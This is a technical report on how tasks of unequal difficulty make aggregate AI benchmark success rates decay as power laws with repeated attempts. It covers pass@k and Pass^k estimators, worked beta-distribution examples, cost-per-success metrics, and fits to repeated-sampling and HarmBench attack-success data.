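# Heavy tails in aggregate success rates across AI evaluation tasks of unequal difficulty

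## What an aggregate success rate averages over

An AI benchmark is a collection of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each answer counts as a success. Researchers run a model on all the tasks and usually publish one number, the share it got right. The tasks can differ enormously in difficulty, so the same model may succeed at one nearly every time and at another once in several hundred tries.

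This spread matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict how the model would do with a thousand tries instead of one, on a million new requests, or on jobs ten times as long. A few very hard tasks or very unusual requests can determine the outcome in those cases, and two benchmarks with the same average can lead to opposite predictions. The spread matters little to someone who only wants to know how the model did on the test.

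### Tasks, attempts and p

A language model normally generates its answers with some randomness, so it can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. For each model and task, the *single-attempt success probability*, p, is the chance that the model succeeds in one attempt. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run the task n times, count the successes c, and estimate p as c/n.

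Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. A program counted as a success if it passed a set of automatic tests. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of them. The paper prints three of the problems with their values of p: 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for decoding a string in which each group of three characters had been rotated.

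The *difficulty distribution* of a benchmark is the distribution of p over all its tasks, for one model. Its mean is the *aggregate success rate*. The distribution changes with the model and its settings, even when the tasks stay the same. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

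### Success over several attempts

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and share the same p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's success rate after k attempts is the average, across its tasks, of the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Some papers call this average "coverage", the share of tasks solved after k attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the average and the share are equal in expectation. They prefer "success rate" because "coverage" suggests that a task is either solved or not.

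The order of operations matters. Here are the three Codex problems, treated as a tiny benchmark:

| Problem | p | pass@10 | pass@100 | Mean attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| Decode rotated string | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 200 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 69 |

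Using the average of 0.36 as p for all three problems gives a predicted pass@10 of 0.99, but the true figure is 0.63. The error is always an overestimate, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more slowly as p increases. Extra attempts are wasted on the easy problem and help little on the hard one.

pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise a success when it turns up. For code, automatic tests do this. When Chen and colleagues took 100 samples per problem from an improved version of Codex, at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. When they had to pick one of the 100 without the tests, by the model's own average log-probability, they got 44.5%.

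A customer-service system needs to succeed reliably, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed *Pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. For a task with success rate p per attempt, this is p^k, assuming independent attempts, and the benchmark figure is the average over tasks. On the simulated retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in one attempt, and its Pass^8 was about 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly read this as a sign of inconsistency. But if every retail task had p = 0.61, Pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured value is more than ten times that, so under the same assumption p must have varied a good deal between tasks, and GPT-4o must have been close to reliable on a sizeable group of them.

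*ASR@k*, the attack success rate at k, is calculated the same way as pass@k, but an attempt counts as a success when the model produces the harmful output that the evaluator was testing for. A higher ASR@k is therefore worse.

### Estimating the metrics from counts

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased, and use another estimator, now the standard one. From n attempts with c successes, it is

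1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, out of the n on record, that contain only failures. Suppose a task yields one success in five attempts and one wants pass@3. There are ten ways to choose three attempts out of the five, and four of them miss the success, so the estimate is 0.6. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. One task proves nothing about bias, of course. But for a task whose true p is 0.2, and hence whose true pass@3 is 0.488, the plug-in estimate from five attempts averages out at 0.415 over many repetitions, and the standard estimator averages out at exactly 0.488.

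By the same reasoning, the estimator for Pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, prove both estimators unbiased and show that the plug-in is too low for pass@k and too high for Pass^k. Neither unbiased estimator exists when some task has fewer than k attempts. Chen and colleagues took 200 attempts per problem to report pass@k for k up to 100. Estimating pass@10,000 would require either 10,000 attempts at every task or a model of how p varies.

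The attempts must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises work that sets n to the number of test cases run on a single program, which counts many checks of one attempt as many attempts. Milder departures from independence are common. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that "independent attempts" isn't quite correct for the ASR data they reanalysed, because sampling on each request ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. They consider the effect on their results second-order.

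### Two benchmarks that both average 50%

A model has an aggregate success rate of 50% both on a coin-flip benchmark, where its probability of success p is 0.5 for every task, and on an all-or-nothing benchmark, where p is 1 for half the tasks and 0 for the rest.

A headline success rate of 50% is compatible with a model that has an even chance of solving each task (the coin-flip benchmark) and with one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others (the all-or-nothing benchmark). The two differ over ten independent attempts. On the coin-flip benchmark, pass@10, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%, while Pass^10, the chance that all ten succeed, is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. On the all-or-nothing benchmark, both average 50% across tasks, however many attempts are allowed.

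The difference lies in where the variation comes from. Results vary by chance between attempts at one task, and they vary because tasks differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same split under the names "prediction noise" and "data noise". For tasks marked simply right or wrong, with aggregate success rate A, it reads

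A(1 − A) = variance of p over tasks + average of p(1 − p).

The left side depends only on the aggregate rate, so at 50% it is always 0.25. On the coin-flip benchmark, all of that comes from chance between attempts, while on the all-or-nothing benchmark, all of it comes from differences between tasks. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a case that Miller works through, a third comes from differences between tasks and two thirds from chance.

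One attempt per task, on tasks drawn at random, therefore cannot distinguish these benchmarks, because each gives a list of marks that are about half ones. Rerunning the same 100 tasks does distinguish them, since the coin-flip score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points while the all-or-nothing score stays the same. If each run uses 100 fresh tasks instead, both scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Wang makes the related point that even a deterministic model has a noisy score, since another equally good set of questions would have given a different result.

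Real benchmarks lie somewhere in between, and repeating each task a few times shows roughly where. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, has three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a Pass^3 of 0.312, meaning it solved 15 tasks every time, 11 sometimes and 22 never. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and Pass^3 were equal, so it solved each task either all three times or never, which is the all-or-nothing pattern. Three successes are weak evidence that p = 1, though, because a task with p = 0.9 succeeds three times in a row 73% of the time. The same caution applies to the label "consistently solved", which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives to tasks that succeed in all n runs, although a task with p < 1 is less likely to get the label as n grows.

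An evaluator can create an all-or-nothing benchmark by accident. Miller considers true/false questions that a model answers in one token (one unit of text), with p, the probability of a correct answer, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If the evaluator sets the sampling temperature to zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p above 0.5 becomes 1 and every p below 0.5 becomes 0. The average stays at 50%, but the variance of p triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts can no longer show how hard each question was before the change.

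Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise across many evaluations. That result concerns the difference in score between two models on the same questions. A question that is hard for both models largely cancels out of that difference, so the result doesn't show that p is nearly the same across tasks.

### Exponential decay, power laws and the heavy tail

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the probability that the task is still unsolved after k attempts decays exponentially with k, because each attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − p. With p = 0.17, every ten attempts cut the unsolved probability to about a sixth of its previous value.

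Under a power law, the unsolved share after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b) for some fixed positive b, so cutting the share by a given factor requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. With b = 0.5, halving the share that remains after 10 attempts takes 40 attempts in total, and halving it again takes 160.

A mixture is an average over unlike components, weighted by how common each one is. The three Codex problems form a small mixture, whose average unsolved share is 64% after one attempt, 37% after ten and 20% after a hundred. Each problem's unsolved share decays exponentially, but the average does not. It drops quickly while the easier problems are being solved, then slowly once only the string-decoding problem is left. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such an average follows a power law when enough tasks, in the right proportions, have success rates near zero.

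In this report, "heavy tail" refers to the number of attempts until the first success on a task drawn at random from the benchmark. The probability that this number exceeds k is the average of (1 − p)^k over tasks, which is 1 − pass@k. The tail is *heavy* if this probability shrinks no faster than a power law k^(−b), where b is the *tail exponent* and a smaller b means a heavier tail. The distribution of p has no long tail, because p lies between 0 and 1, but many tasks can have p near 0, and that region is the *hard tail*. Schaeffer and colleagues instead call the distribution of p "heavy tailed" when enough of it lies close to zero.

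The tail can be heavy even when the distribution of p does not look extreme. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of needing more than k attempts to get a first success is 1/(k + 1). This is a power law with b = 1 for large k, and the mean number of attempts is infinite. On the all-or-nothing benchmark, half the tasks are never solved, so the chance of needing more than k attempts never falls below one half.

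An evaluator often cannot tell from the data whether a task has p = 0 or a very small p. The string-decoding problem, with p = 0.005, has a 37% chance of producing no success in 200 attempts. After seeing 200 failures, an evaluator could not say whether the next thousand attempts would all fail or would almost certainly include a success.

### Three ways to extrapolate

The simplest way to extrapolate an aggregate success rate is to keep the tasks fixed and increase the number of attempts at each. After enough attempts, only tasks with a small per-attempt success probability p remain unsolved, so this hard tail determines the extrapolated rate.

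A developer may test a few thousand requests before release, and users may then send many millions, most of them only once. This increases the number of different queries, not the number of attempts at each. The *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the behaviour tested for, varies across queries. Problems come from rare queries on which it is unusually high, so the upper end of the distribution matters here, not the end near zero.

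Extrapolating a success rate to longer tasks means predicting performance on different tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tracks how Pass^k falls as tasks take longer. The evaluation organisation METR summarises a model by its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. There are at least two possible explanations for a success rate that falls with length. The model may have a constant chance of failing at each step, or more of the longer tasks may be ones it cannot do at all. An average over tasks of the same length does not distinguish between these explanations.

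## How a spread of difficulties turns exponential decay into a power law

For a fixed set of tasks, the shape of the difficulty distribution near p = 0 determines whether the unsolved share falls as a power law as the number of attempts grows, and with what exponent.

### From one task to the average

Write f(p) for the density of the difficulty distribution, so that f(p) dp is the share of tasks whose success probability lies in a narrow interval of width dp around p. The unsolved share after k attempts is then

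U(k) = 1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

The factor (1 − p)^k acts as a soft cut-off near p = 1/k. After 100 attempts, a task with p = 10% has about a 0.003% chance of still being unsolved, compared with 37% for p = 1% and 90% for p = 0.1%. The factor therefore removes almost all tasks with p well above 1/k from the integral and keeps almost all those with p well below it. As k grows, the cut-off moves towards 0, so the integral's rate of decay depends on how many tasks remain below the cut-off.

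Suppose that near 0 the density behaves like C p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation that substitutes z = kp, so that p = z/k and dp = dz/k:

U(k) ≈ ∫ C (z/k)^(b−1) e^(−z) dz/k = C k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The last integral doesn't contain k. It defines the gamma function Γ(b), which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole (for a whole number n, Γ(n) is (n − 1)!). The factor k^(−b) comes from multiplying the width of the window of tasks that still matter, which is 1/k, by the density at the edge of that window, which is proportional to (1/k)^(b−1).

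Under the same assumption, the share of tasks with p below 1/k is C k^(−b)/b, so the share still unsolved after k attempts is Γ(b + 1) times that share. For b between 0 and 1, Γ(b + 1) lies between 0.88 and 1, so the share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts is roughly the share with p below one in a thousand, or slightly less.

### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this behaviour of the density is sufficient for a power law and, under some further conditions, also necessary.

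Their sufficiency theorem assumes that there are positive constants b, C, θ and δ such that, for all p between 0 and δ,

f(p) = C p^(b−1) + an error of order p^(b−1+θ).

The error term requires the density to settle down to a pure power as p approaches 0, and θ measures how fast it does so. The theorem says nothing about the shape of f above δ. It concludes that, for large k,

−log(pass@k) ~ C Γ(b) k^(−b),

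where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The same holds for the unsolved share itself, because −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small.

The printed proof has a small gap. It bounds the contribution from tasks with p above c/k by e^(−c), then treats this as negligible for large enough c. But if c is fixed, the bound doesn't shrink as k grows. The theorem still holds, because the proof works if c grows slowly with k, for example as (log k)².

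The necessity theorem runs the other way. If −log(pass@k) ~ A k^(−b) for some positive A and b, then

f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b)) p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

This requires that no positive share of tasks has p exactly 0, and that f is continuous near 0 without "pathological oscillations". Continuity here has to mean continuity just above 0, since the density is infinite at 0 when b < 1. The ban on oscillations is also needed, because a density that swung between half and one and a half times p^(b−1), faster and faster towards 0, would produce the same power law without satisfying the conclusion. A classical theorem about Laplace transforms gives a version that needs no such condition, in which the share of tasks with p below x must behave like A x^b/Γ(b + 1) for small x. That is enough for most purposes, since it still determines how many hard tasks there are.

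*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) suggests recovering the whole distribution of difficulty from a pass@k curve by inverting the Laplace transform. This works in principle, but small errors in the curve can produce large errors in the recovered distribution, and a curve that stops at k = 100 gives little information about tasks with p far below 1%.

Both theorems assume independent attempts. Levi also considers a model in which every task has the same p but later attempts add less and less new information, so that k attempts are worth only

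1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

independent ones. With κ = 1 this sum grows like log k, and the unsolved share follows a power law although the tasks are identical. Tasks that all had p = 33% would give b = 0.4. Levi reports that this model and a spread of difficulties both fit published pass@k curves well, so the shape of the average curve can't decide between them.

Plotting each task's curve separately doesn't show whether the slow decay comes from differences between tasks either, if the curves come from the standard estimator. For k much smaller than n, its estimate of the failure rate, C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), is close to (1 − c/n)^k, which is exponential in k whatever the data. How the attempts were made is better evidence. Answers sampled separately from the same model with the same prompt and settings are independent by construction, so if their average failure rate decays slowly,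 differences between tasks must be the cause. Levi's alternative is more of a concern where one attempt influences the next.

### Which distributions give a power law

The table gives the unsolved share for several difficulty distributions.

| Distribution of p | Density near p = 0 | Unsolved share for large k |
|---|---|---|
| Same p for every task | No tasks | (1 − p)^k |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Flat | 1/(k + 1), so b = 1 |
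| Beta(α, β) | Proportional to p^(α−1) | [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] k^(−α), so b = α |
| Kumaraswamy(α, β) | Proportional to p^(α−1) | αβ Γ(α) k^(−α), so b = α |
| Uniform from a > 0 to 1 | No tasks below a | (1 − a)^k/(k + 1) |
| Density proportional to e^(−c/p) | Vanishes faster than any power | Roughly e^(−2√(ck)) |
| Log-normal | Vanishes faster than any power, but slowly | Exponent rises with log k |
| Share s of tasks with p = 0 | Spike at 0 | Levels off at s |

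The uniform distribution has no surplus of hard tasks, yet its unsolved share still follows a power law, with b = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues show that any continuous density with a finite, positive value at p = 0 gives the same exponent. A power law therefore doesn't show that hard tasks have piled up near 0. That requires b < 1, in which case the density becomes infinite as p approaches 0. A power law can arise even when hard tasks are scarce. The density of Beta(2, 4) falls to zero at p = 0, but its unsolved share follows a power law with b = 2, and 0.18% of its tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts.

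The beta distribution is a flexible family of shapes on the interval from 0 to 1. Its first parameter, α, sets the behaviour near p = 0 and is therefore the tail exponent. The Kumaraswamy distribution behaves like the beta near 0 and has a simpler formula for the share of tasks below a given p. In both cases β affects the constant in front of the power law and leaves the exponent alone. (Levi uses a beta distribution for the failure probability 1 − p, which swaps the parameters, so Levi's β is b here.)

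If no task has p below some floor a, the decay eventually becomes exponential, but this is visible only when k approaches 1/a. With p uniform from 0.001 to 1, the unsolved share after 100 attempts is 0.90%, against 0.99% for the uniform distribution that starts at 0, a difference an evaluator could hardly detect. After 10,000 attempts, the shares are about 5 in a billion and 1 in 10,000. A straight line on a log-log plot up to k = 100 therefore does not rule out a break at k = 1,000.

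A density can extend down to p = 0 and still be too thin there to produce a power law. If it vanishes like exp(−c/p^a) as p approaches 0, with c and a positive, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. The table's e^(−2√(ck)) is the case a = 1. As p increases, e^(−kp) falls and e^(−c/p) rises, and their product reaches its maximum, e^(−2√(ck)), at p = √(c/k).

The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, is a natural guess if many independent factors multiply to make a task hard. It has no fixed tail exponent. With a median p of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm of p, half of the tasks have p below 1 in 100, 12.5% below 1 in 1,000, 1.1% below 1 in 10,000, and 0.03% below 1 in 100,000. (A small part of this distribution lies above p = 1 and has to be cut off, which barely affects the hard tail.) Each tenfold step cuts the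 share by a larger factor, first 4, then 12, then 39, so the exponent b rises from 0.6 to 1.1 to 1.6. Over any one of these steps the curve could be mistaken for a power law, and extending that power law would overestimate how hard the remaining tasks are.

Impossible tasks cause the opposite error. If a share s of the tasks has p = 0, the unsolved share can't fall below s, so the curve flattens out. Levi's formula allows for this with a factor that caps pass@k below 1. The necessity theorem excludes impossible tasks, because −log(pass@k) would approach −log(1 − s) rather than 0.

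### A worked example: Beta(0.4, 4)

Consider a benchmark whose p follows Beta(0.4, 4). These parameters are in line with Levi's fits to pass@k curves on coding and mathematics tasks, which gave a typical b of about 0.35, with the other parameter between 2 and 20. The mean of p is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, but the median is about 3.8%, and 30% of the tasks have p below 1%.

For a beta distribution the unsolved share has an exact formula,

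U(k) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

which gives the second column below. The third column shows a benchmark with the same mean on which every task has p = 1/11.

| Attempts k | Unsolved, Beta(0.4, 4) | Unsolved, every p = 1/11 | Beta(0.4, 4) tasks with p < 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.007% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 4 × 10^(−42) | 12% |
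| 10,000 | 4% | below 10^(−400) | 5% |

After 100 attempts, fewer than one task in 10,000 remains unsolved on the benchmark with equal p, while more than a quarter remain unsolved on the other. On that second benchmark, each further tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share to about 40% of its previous value, since 10^(−0.4) is 0.398. Halving the unsolved share takes 5.7 times as many attempts. The last column also supports the rule of thumb, since the share of tasks with p below 1/k is slightly above the unsolved share, and the two fall at about the same rate once k is large.

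The slowdown comes from selection. Each task's difficulty stays the same, but the tasks still unsolved are harder on average. Tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts have a mean p of 0.4/104.4, or about 0.4%, which is 24 times lower than the benchmark's average. After 1,000 attempts, the mean p of the unsolved tasks is about 0.04%. For a tail exponent b, the model's chance of solving a task on the next attempt after k failures is roughly b/k.

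The power law appears only after many attempts. On a log-log plot of the unsolved share, the slope corresponds to an exponent of 0.19 between 1 and 10 attempts and 0.35 between 10 and 100, and it gets close to 0.4 only after that. If the plot uses −log(pass@k), as Schaeffer and colleagues do, the exponents over the same two ranges are 0.43 and 0.47, followed by 0.43 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.41 between 1,000 and 10,000. Both versions converge on the true exponent, the first from below and the second from above. For the same data, a line drawn from the first attempt to the hundredth would give 0.27 on the first plot and 0.45 on the second.

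Adding a few impossible tasks substantially changes the unsolved share after many attempts. If 5% of the benchmark has p = 0 and the rest follows Beta(0.4, 4), the unsolved share is 30% after 100 attempts, 15% after 1,000 and 9% after 10,000. At 100 attempts, this is only modestly above the original 26%. At 10,000, it is more than double what it would be without the impossible tasks, and those tasks make up over half of what remains unsolved.

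A real benchmark also has a finite number of tasks, so one of them is the hardest. If 128 tasks are drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), the smallest p is more likely than not below one in a million. The average will decay exponentially once k is well beyond the reciprocal of that p, but few evaluators will ever reach so large a k. Long before that, the unsolved share consists of a handful of tasks, and whether they have p of one in ten thousand or one in ten million is largely a matter of chance.

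### When the average waiting time is infinite

A task with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to solve. The mean over a benchmark is the average of 1/p, and near p = 0 the density contributes

∫ (1/p) C p^(b−1) dp = C ∫ p^(b−2) dp.

This integral is finite at its lower end only if b > 1. If b ≤ 1, the mean number of attempts to a first success is infinite, even though every task has p > 0 and so a finite mean of its own. Adding up the unsolved shares gives the same result, because the mean equals U(0) + U(1) + U(2) + …, and a sum of terms k^(−b) diverges for b ≤ 1.

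The mean number of attempts needed to solve a task can be infinite even when the median is modest. On the Beta(0.4, 4) benchmark, the median is 18, but rare tasks that take extremely long make the mean infinite. Any cap on attempts makes the mean finite, at a value that depends on the cap. An evaluator who stops each task at its first success or after 100 attempts will make 40 attempts per task on average. With a cap of 1,000 the average is 172, and with a cap of 10,000 it is 702.

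How much the infinite mean matters depends on how far b is below 1. For uniform p, where b = 1, the mean number of attempts grows only logarithmically with the cap on attempts. It is still under 10 per task with a cap of 10,000, so the divergence has little practical effect. At b = 0.4, the divergence affects the average at every budget.

Without a cap, the average of 1/p over a finite benchmark is finite if no p is 0, but it depends heavily on the benchmark's size. The hardest of n tasks typically has p of order n^(−1/b), so the average grows like n^(1/b − 1). At b = 0.4, a benchmark ten times as large would typically have a mean waiting time about 30 times as long, for the same model and kind of task. Among the three Codex problems, the string-decoding problem alone accounted for almost all of the mean.

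*DecompRL* (2026) describes the same tail in terms of the number of attempts needed. If pass@k equals exp(−a k^(−b)) exactly, the logarithm of that number follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random quantities, with scale 1/b. For b = 0.4, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 25 in the number of attempts. The paper suggests imagining that a task has several hidden dimensions of difficulty and is as hard as the worst one. The Gumbel form fits that picture but is weak evidence for it, since it follows from the assumed curve alone.

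The infinite mean affects how best to allocate a fixed number of attempts. Meir and colleagues compare two policies for solving as many different tasks as possible. The first works on each task until it is solved and then moves on. With b below 1, the number of tasks solved grows only as t^b, where t is the total number of attempts, because the policy eventually gets stuck on a very hard task. The second makes one attempt at each task in turn, drops the solved ones and sends the others to the back of the queue. With an unlimited supply of fresh tasks, it solves one task per 1/(mean p) attempts, so the number solved grows linearly with t. Meir and colleagues prove that, for any difficulty distribution, the best interval for switching tasks is one attempt, since each failure is evidence that the task is hard.

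When tasks' success rates are drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), working on each task until it is solved yields about 17 solved tasks in 10,000 attempts and about 44 in 100,000. Trying each task once yields about 909 and 9,091. The number solved this way grows linearly only while there are new tasks to try. On a fixed benchmark, the remaining tasks are mostly hard after a few rounds, and the share still unsolved after each round again follows the power law.

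### Expected cost per success

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber capabilities, argues that a low success rate can be falsely reassuring when attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes an additional metric, *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. On one of its challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

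For a single task this is the cost of an attempt divided by p, which serves Irregular's purpose. A benchmark is harder to summarize in one figure, because there are two valid ways to combine the tasks and they measure different things. Averaging the two challenges' figures gives about $595. Running both challenges equally often and pooling the results would give about $750, because the second challenge's expensive failures enter the total.

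With a heavy tail, the choice of method matters more than the model does. Suppose that every attempt costs $1 and that p follows Beta(0.4, 4):

| Method | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| Same number of attempts at every task, every success counted | $11 |
| Stop at first success or after 100 attempts | $54 |
| Stop at first success or after 1,000 attempts | $193 |
| Stop at first success or after 10,000 attempts | $733 |
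| Average over tasks of (cost per attempt)/p | Infinite |

The first row is $1 divided by the mean of p, and the easy tasks dominate it because the hundredth success at a trivial task counts as much as the first success at a hard one. In the next three rows each task can succeed only once, so failures on hard tasks weigh more, and raising the cap raises the model's apparent cost. The last row gives every task equal weight, and the hardest tasks alone determine the result.

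In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) also divide the cost of an attempt by p to get a problem's "cost-of-pass", which is infinite if the model never succeeds. To keep the average finite, they replace the model's cost with a human expert's fee wherever the expert is cheaper, before averaging over problems. This makes economic sense, since nobody would pay a model more than a person for the same answer, but when b is below 1 the average depends largely on the expert's fee. If an attempt costs one cent, p follows Beta(0.4, 4) and an expert charges $10 per task, the average is about $1.95, and more than 60% of that is the expert's fee for the hardest 12% of tasks. If the expert charges $100, the average rises to about $7.90, although the model has not changed.

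The right figure depends on whether the person paying can choose among tasks. Irregular considers attackers who can try many targets and need only an occasional success. The pooled figure in the first row is the right one for them because they can skip the hard tasks. For someone who needs one particular task done, the relevant figure is that task's own 1/p, which can be thousands of times higher. Irregular similarly says that cost per success is less informative about attacks on a specific, well-defended target, but its reason is that failed attempts can alert the defenders or close off the route.

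Irregular also treats a lack of successes as a likely sign of a real limit on the model's ability. That inference is unsafe on a benchmark with a heavy tail. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example every task is solvable, yet 26% produce no success in 100 attempts, and about 60% of those would be solved by the thousandth. Irregular's advice to report how much was spent before giving up is therefore important. The amount spent also gives a lower bound on the expected cost per success. After N failures in a row, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. A task that is still unsolved after $10,000 of equally priced attempts probably costs more than $3,300 per success. The failures put no upper limit on the cost, because p may be 0.

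## Measured difficulty distributions, and whether the curves are power laws

A tail exponent is useful only if the share of unsolved tasks in a real benchmark falls as a power of the number of attempts. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments, which used at most a few hundred tasks per benchmark and up to 10,000 attempts per task.

### The repeated-sampling experiments

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from Meta's chat models Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The problems were 128 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder mathematics problems from MATH, 130 formal-proof problems from MiniF2F-MATH, and programming contest problems from CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, where models have to repair real software, they made 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. They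 also tested smaller models on MATH and CodeContests, including Pythia, a family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, but the shape of their curves is still the main evidence on the question.

Success rates rose smoothly with the number of attempts. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Pythia 160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

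Brown and colleagues modelled the logarithm of pass@k as a power law, which in this report's notation is

−log(pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b).

If −log(pass@k) follows a power law in k, plotting it against k on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Most of the curves in "Large Language Monkeys" are close to straight when plotted this way. The paper describes the fits as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and singles out MiniF2F-MATH as the worst case, where the curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct doesn't follow the formula closely.

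### Difficulty task by task

Schaeffer and colleagues examined the individual tasks in two datasets. The first is the Pythia results on the 128 MATH problems. The second comes from Hughes and colleagues, who gave seven chat models 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the fitted constants, and its last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Benchmark | a | b | Success after 10,000 attempts, by the formula |
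|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | 8.026 | 0.194 | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 6.591 | 0.280 | 61% |
| Pythia 410M | MATH | 5.524 | 0.286 | 67% |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | 5.452 | 0.315 | 74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | MATH | 4.104 | 0.336 | 83% |
| Pythia 6.9B | MATH | 4.255 | 0.348 | 84% |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | 4.113 | 0.370 | 87% |
| "Claude 3.5 Opus" | HarmBench | 2.630 | 0.448 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HarmBench | 3.436 | 0.312 | 82% |
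| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 3.639 | 0.395 | 91% |
| GPT-4o Mini | HarmBench | 3.637 | 0.492 | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HarmBench | 6.158 | 0.303 | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HarmBench | 6.296 | 0.256 | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | HarmBench | none | none | none |

(Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus, so that label is probably a slip.)

All the fitted exponents are below 0.5. If they are the true tail exponents, the mean number of attempts to a first success is infinite for every model in the table with a fitted exponent.

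Schaeffer and colleagues found that −log of the success rate falls exponentially with k on each problem and request. This alone is weak evidence, because the standard estimator produces exponential-looking curves whatever the data. But Brown and colleagues drew the 10,000 answers to each MATH problem independently, so the slow decay of the average on MATH must come from differences between problems.

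The distribution of p differs greatly between models. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct had p above 75% on 84 of the 128 problems and below 10% on only five. For most of the models Schaeffer and colleagues studied, even the easiest task had a p of perhaps 0.01 or 0.1. They therefore fitted a Kumaraswamy distribution with an extra parameter for the largest possible p. This improves the fit for the easiest tasks without changing the exponent near p = 0.

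The measurements are least informative about the hardest problems. In 10,000 attempts per problem, Pythia 160M solved 73 of the 128 MATH problems at least once and never solved the other 55. For each of those 55, the success rate per attempt, p, is probably below 3 in 10,000, but the counts can't distinguish a problem with p = 1 in 20,000 from one with p = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rely on the fitted distribution to estimate how p varies among these problems.

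With a fixed number of attempts per task, an evaluator cannot test whether the density of success probabilities p follows a power law all the way down to p = 0, even with unlimited tasks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) considers this case, with n attempts at each task. The probability of c successes is a polynomial of degree n in p, so the success counts depend on the difficulty distribution only through the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Many distributions share those n averages, and they can give different values of pass@k for every k above n. An evaluator can test whether the pass@k curve behaves like a power law over some range of k, but a forecast needs that behavior to continue beyond the data.

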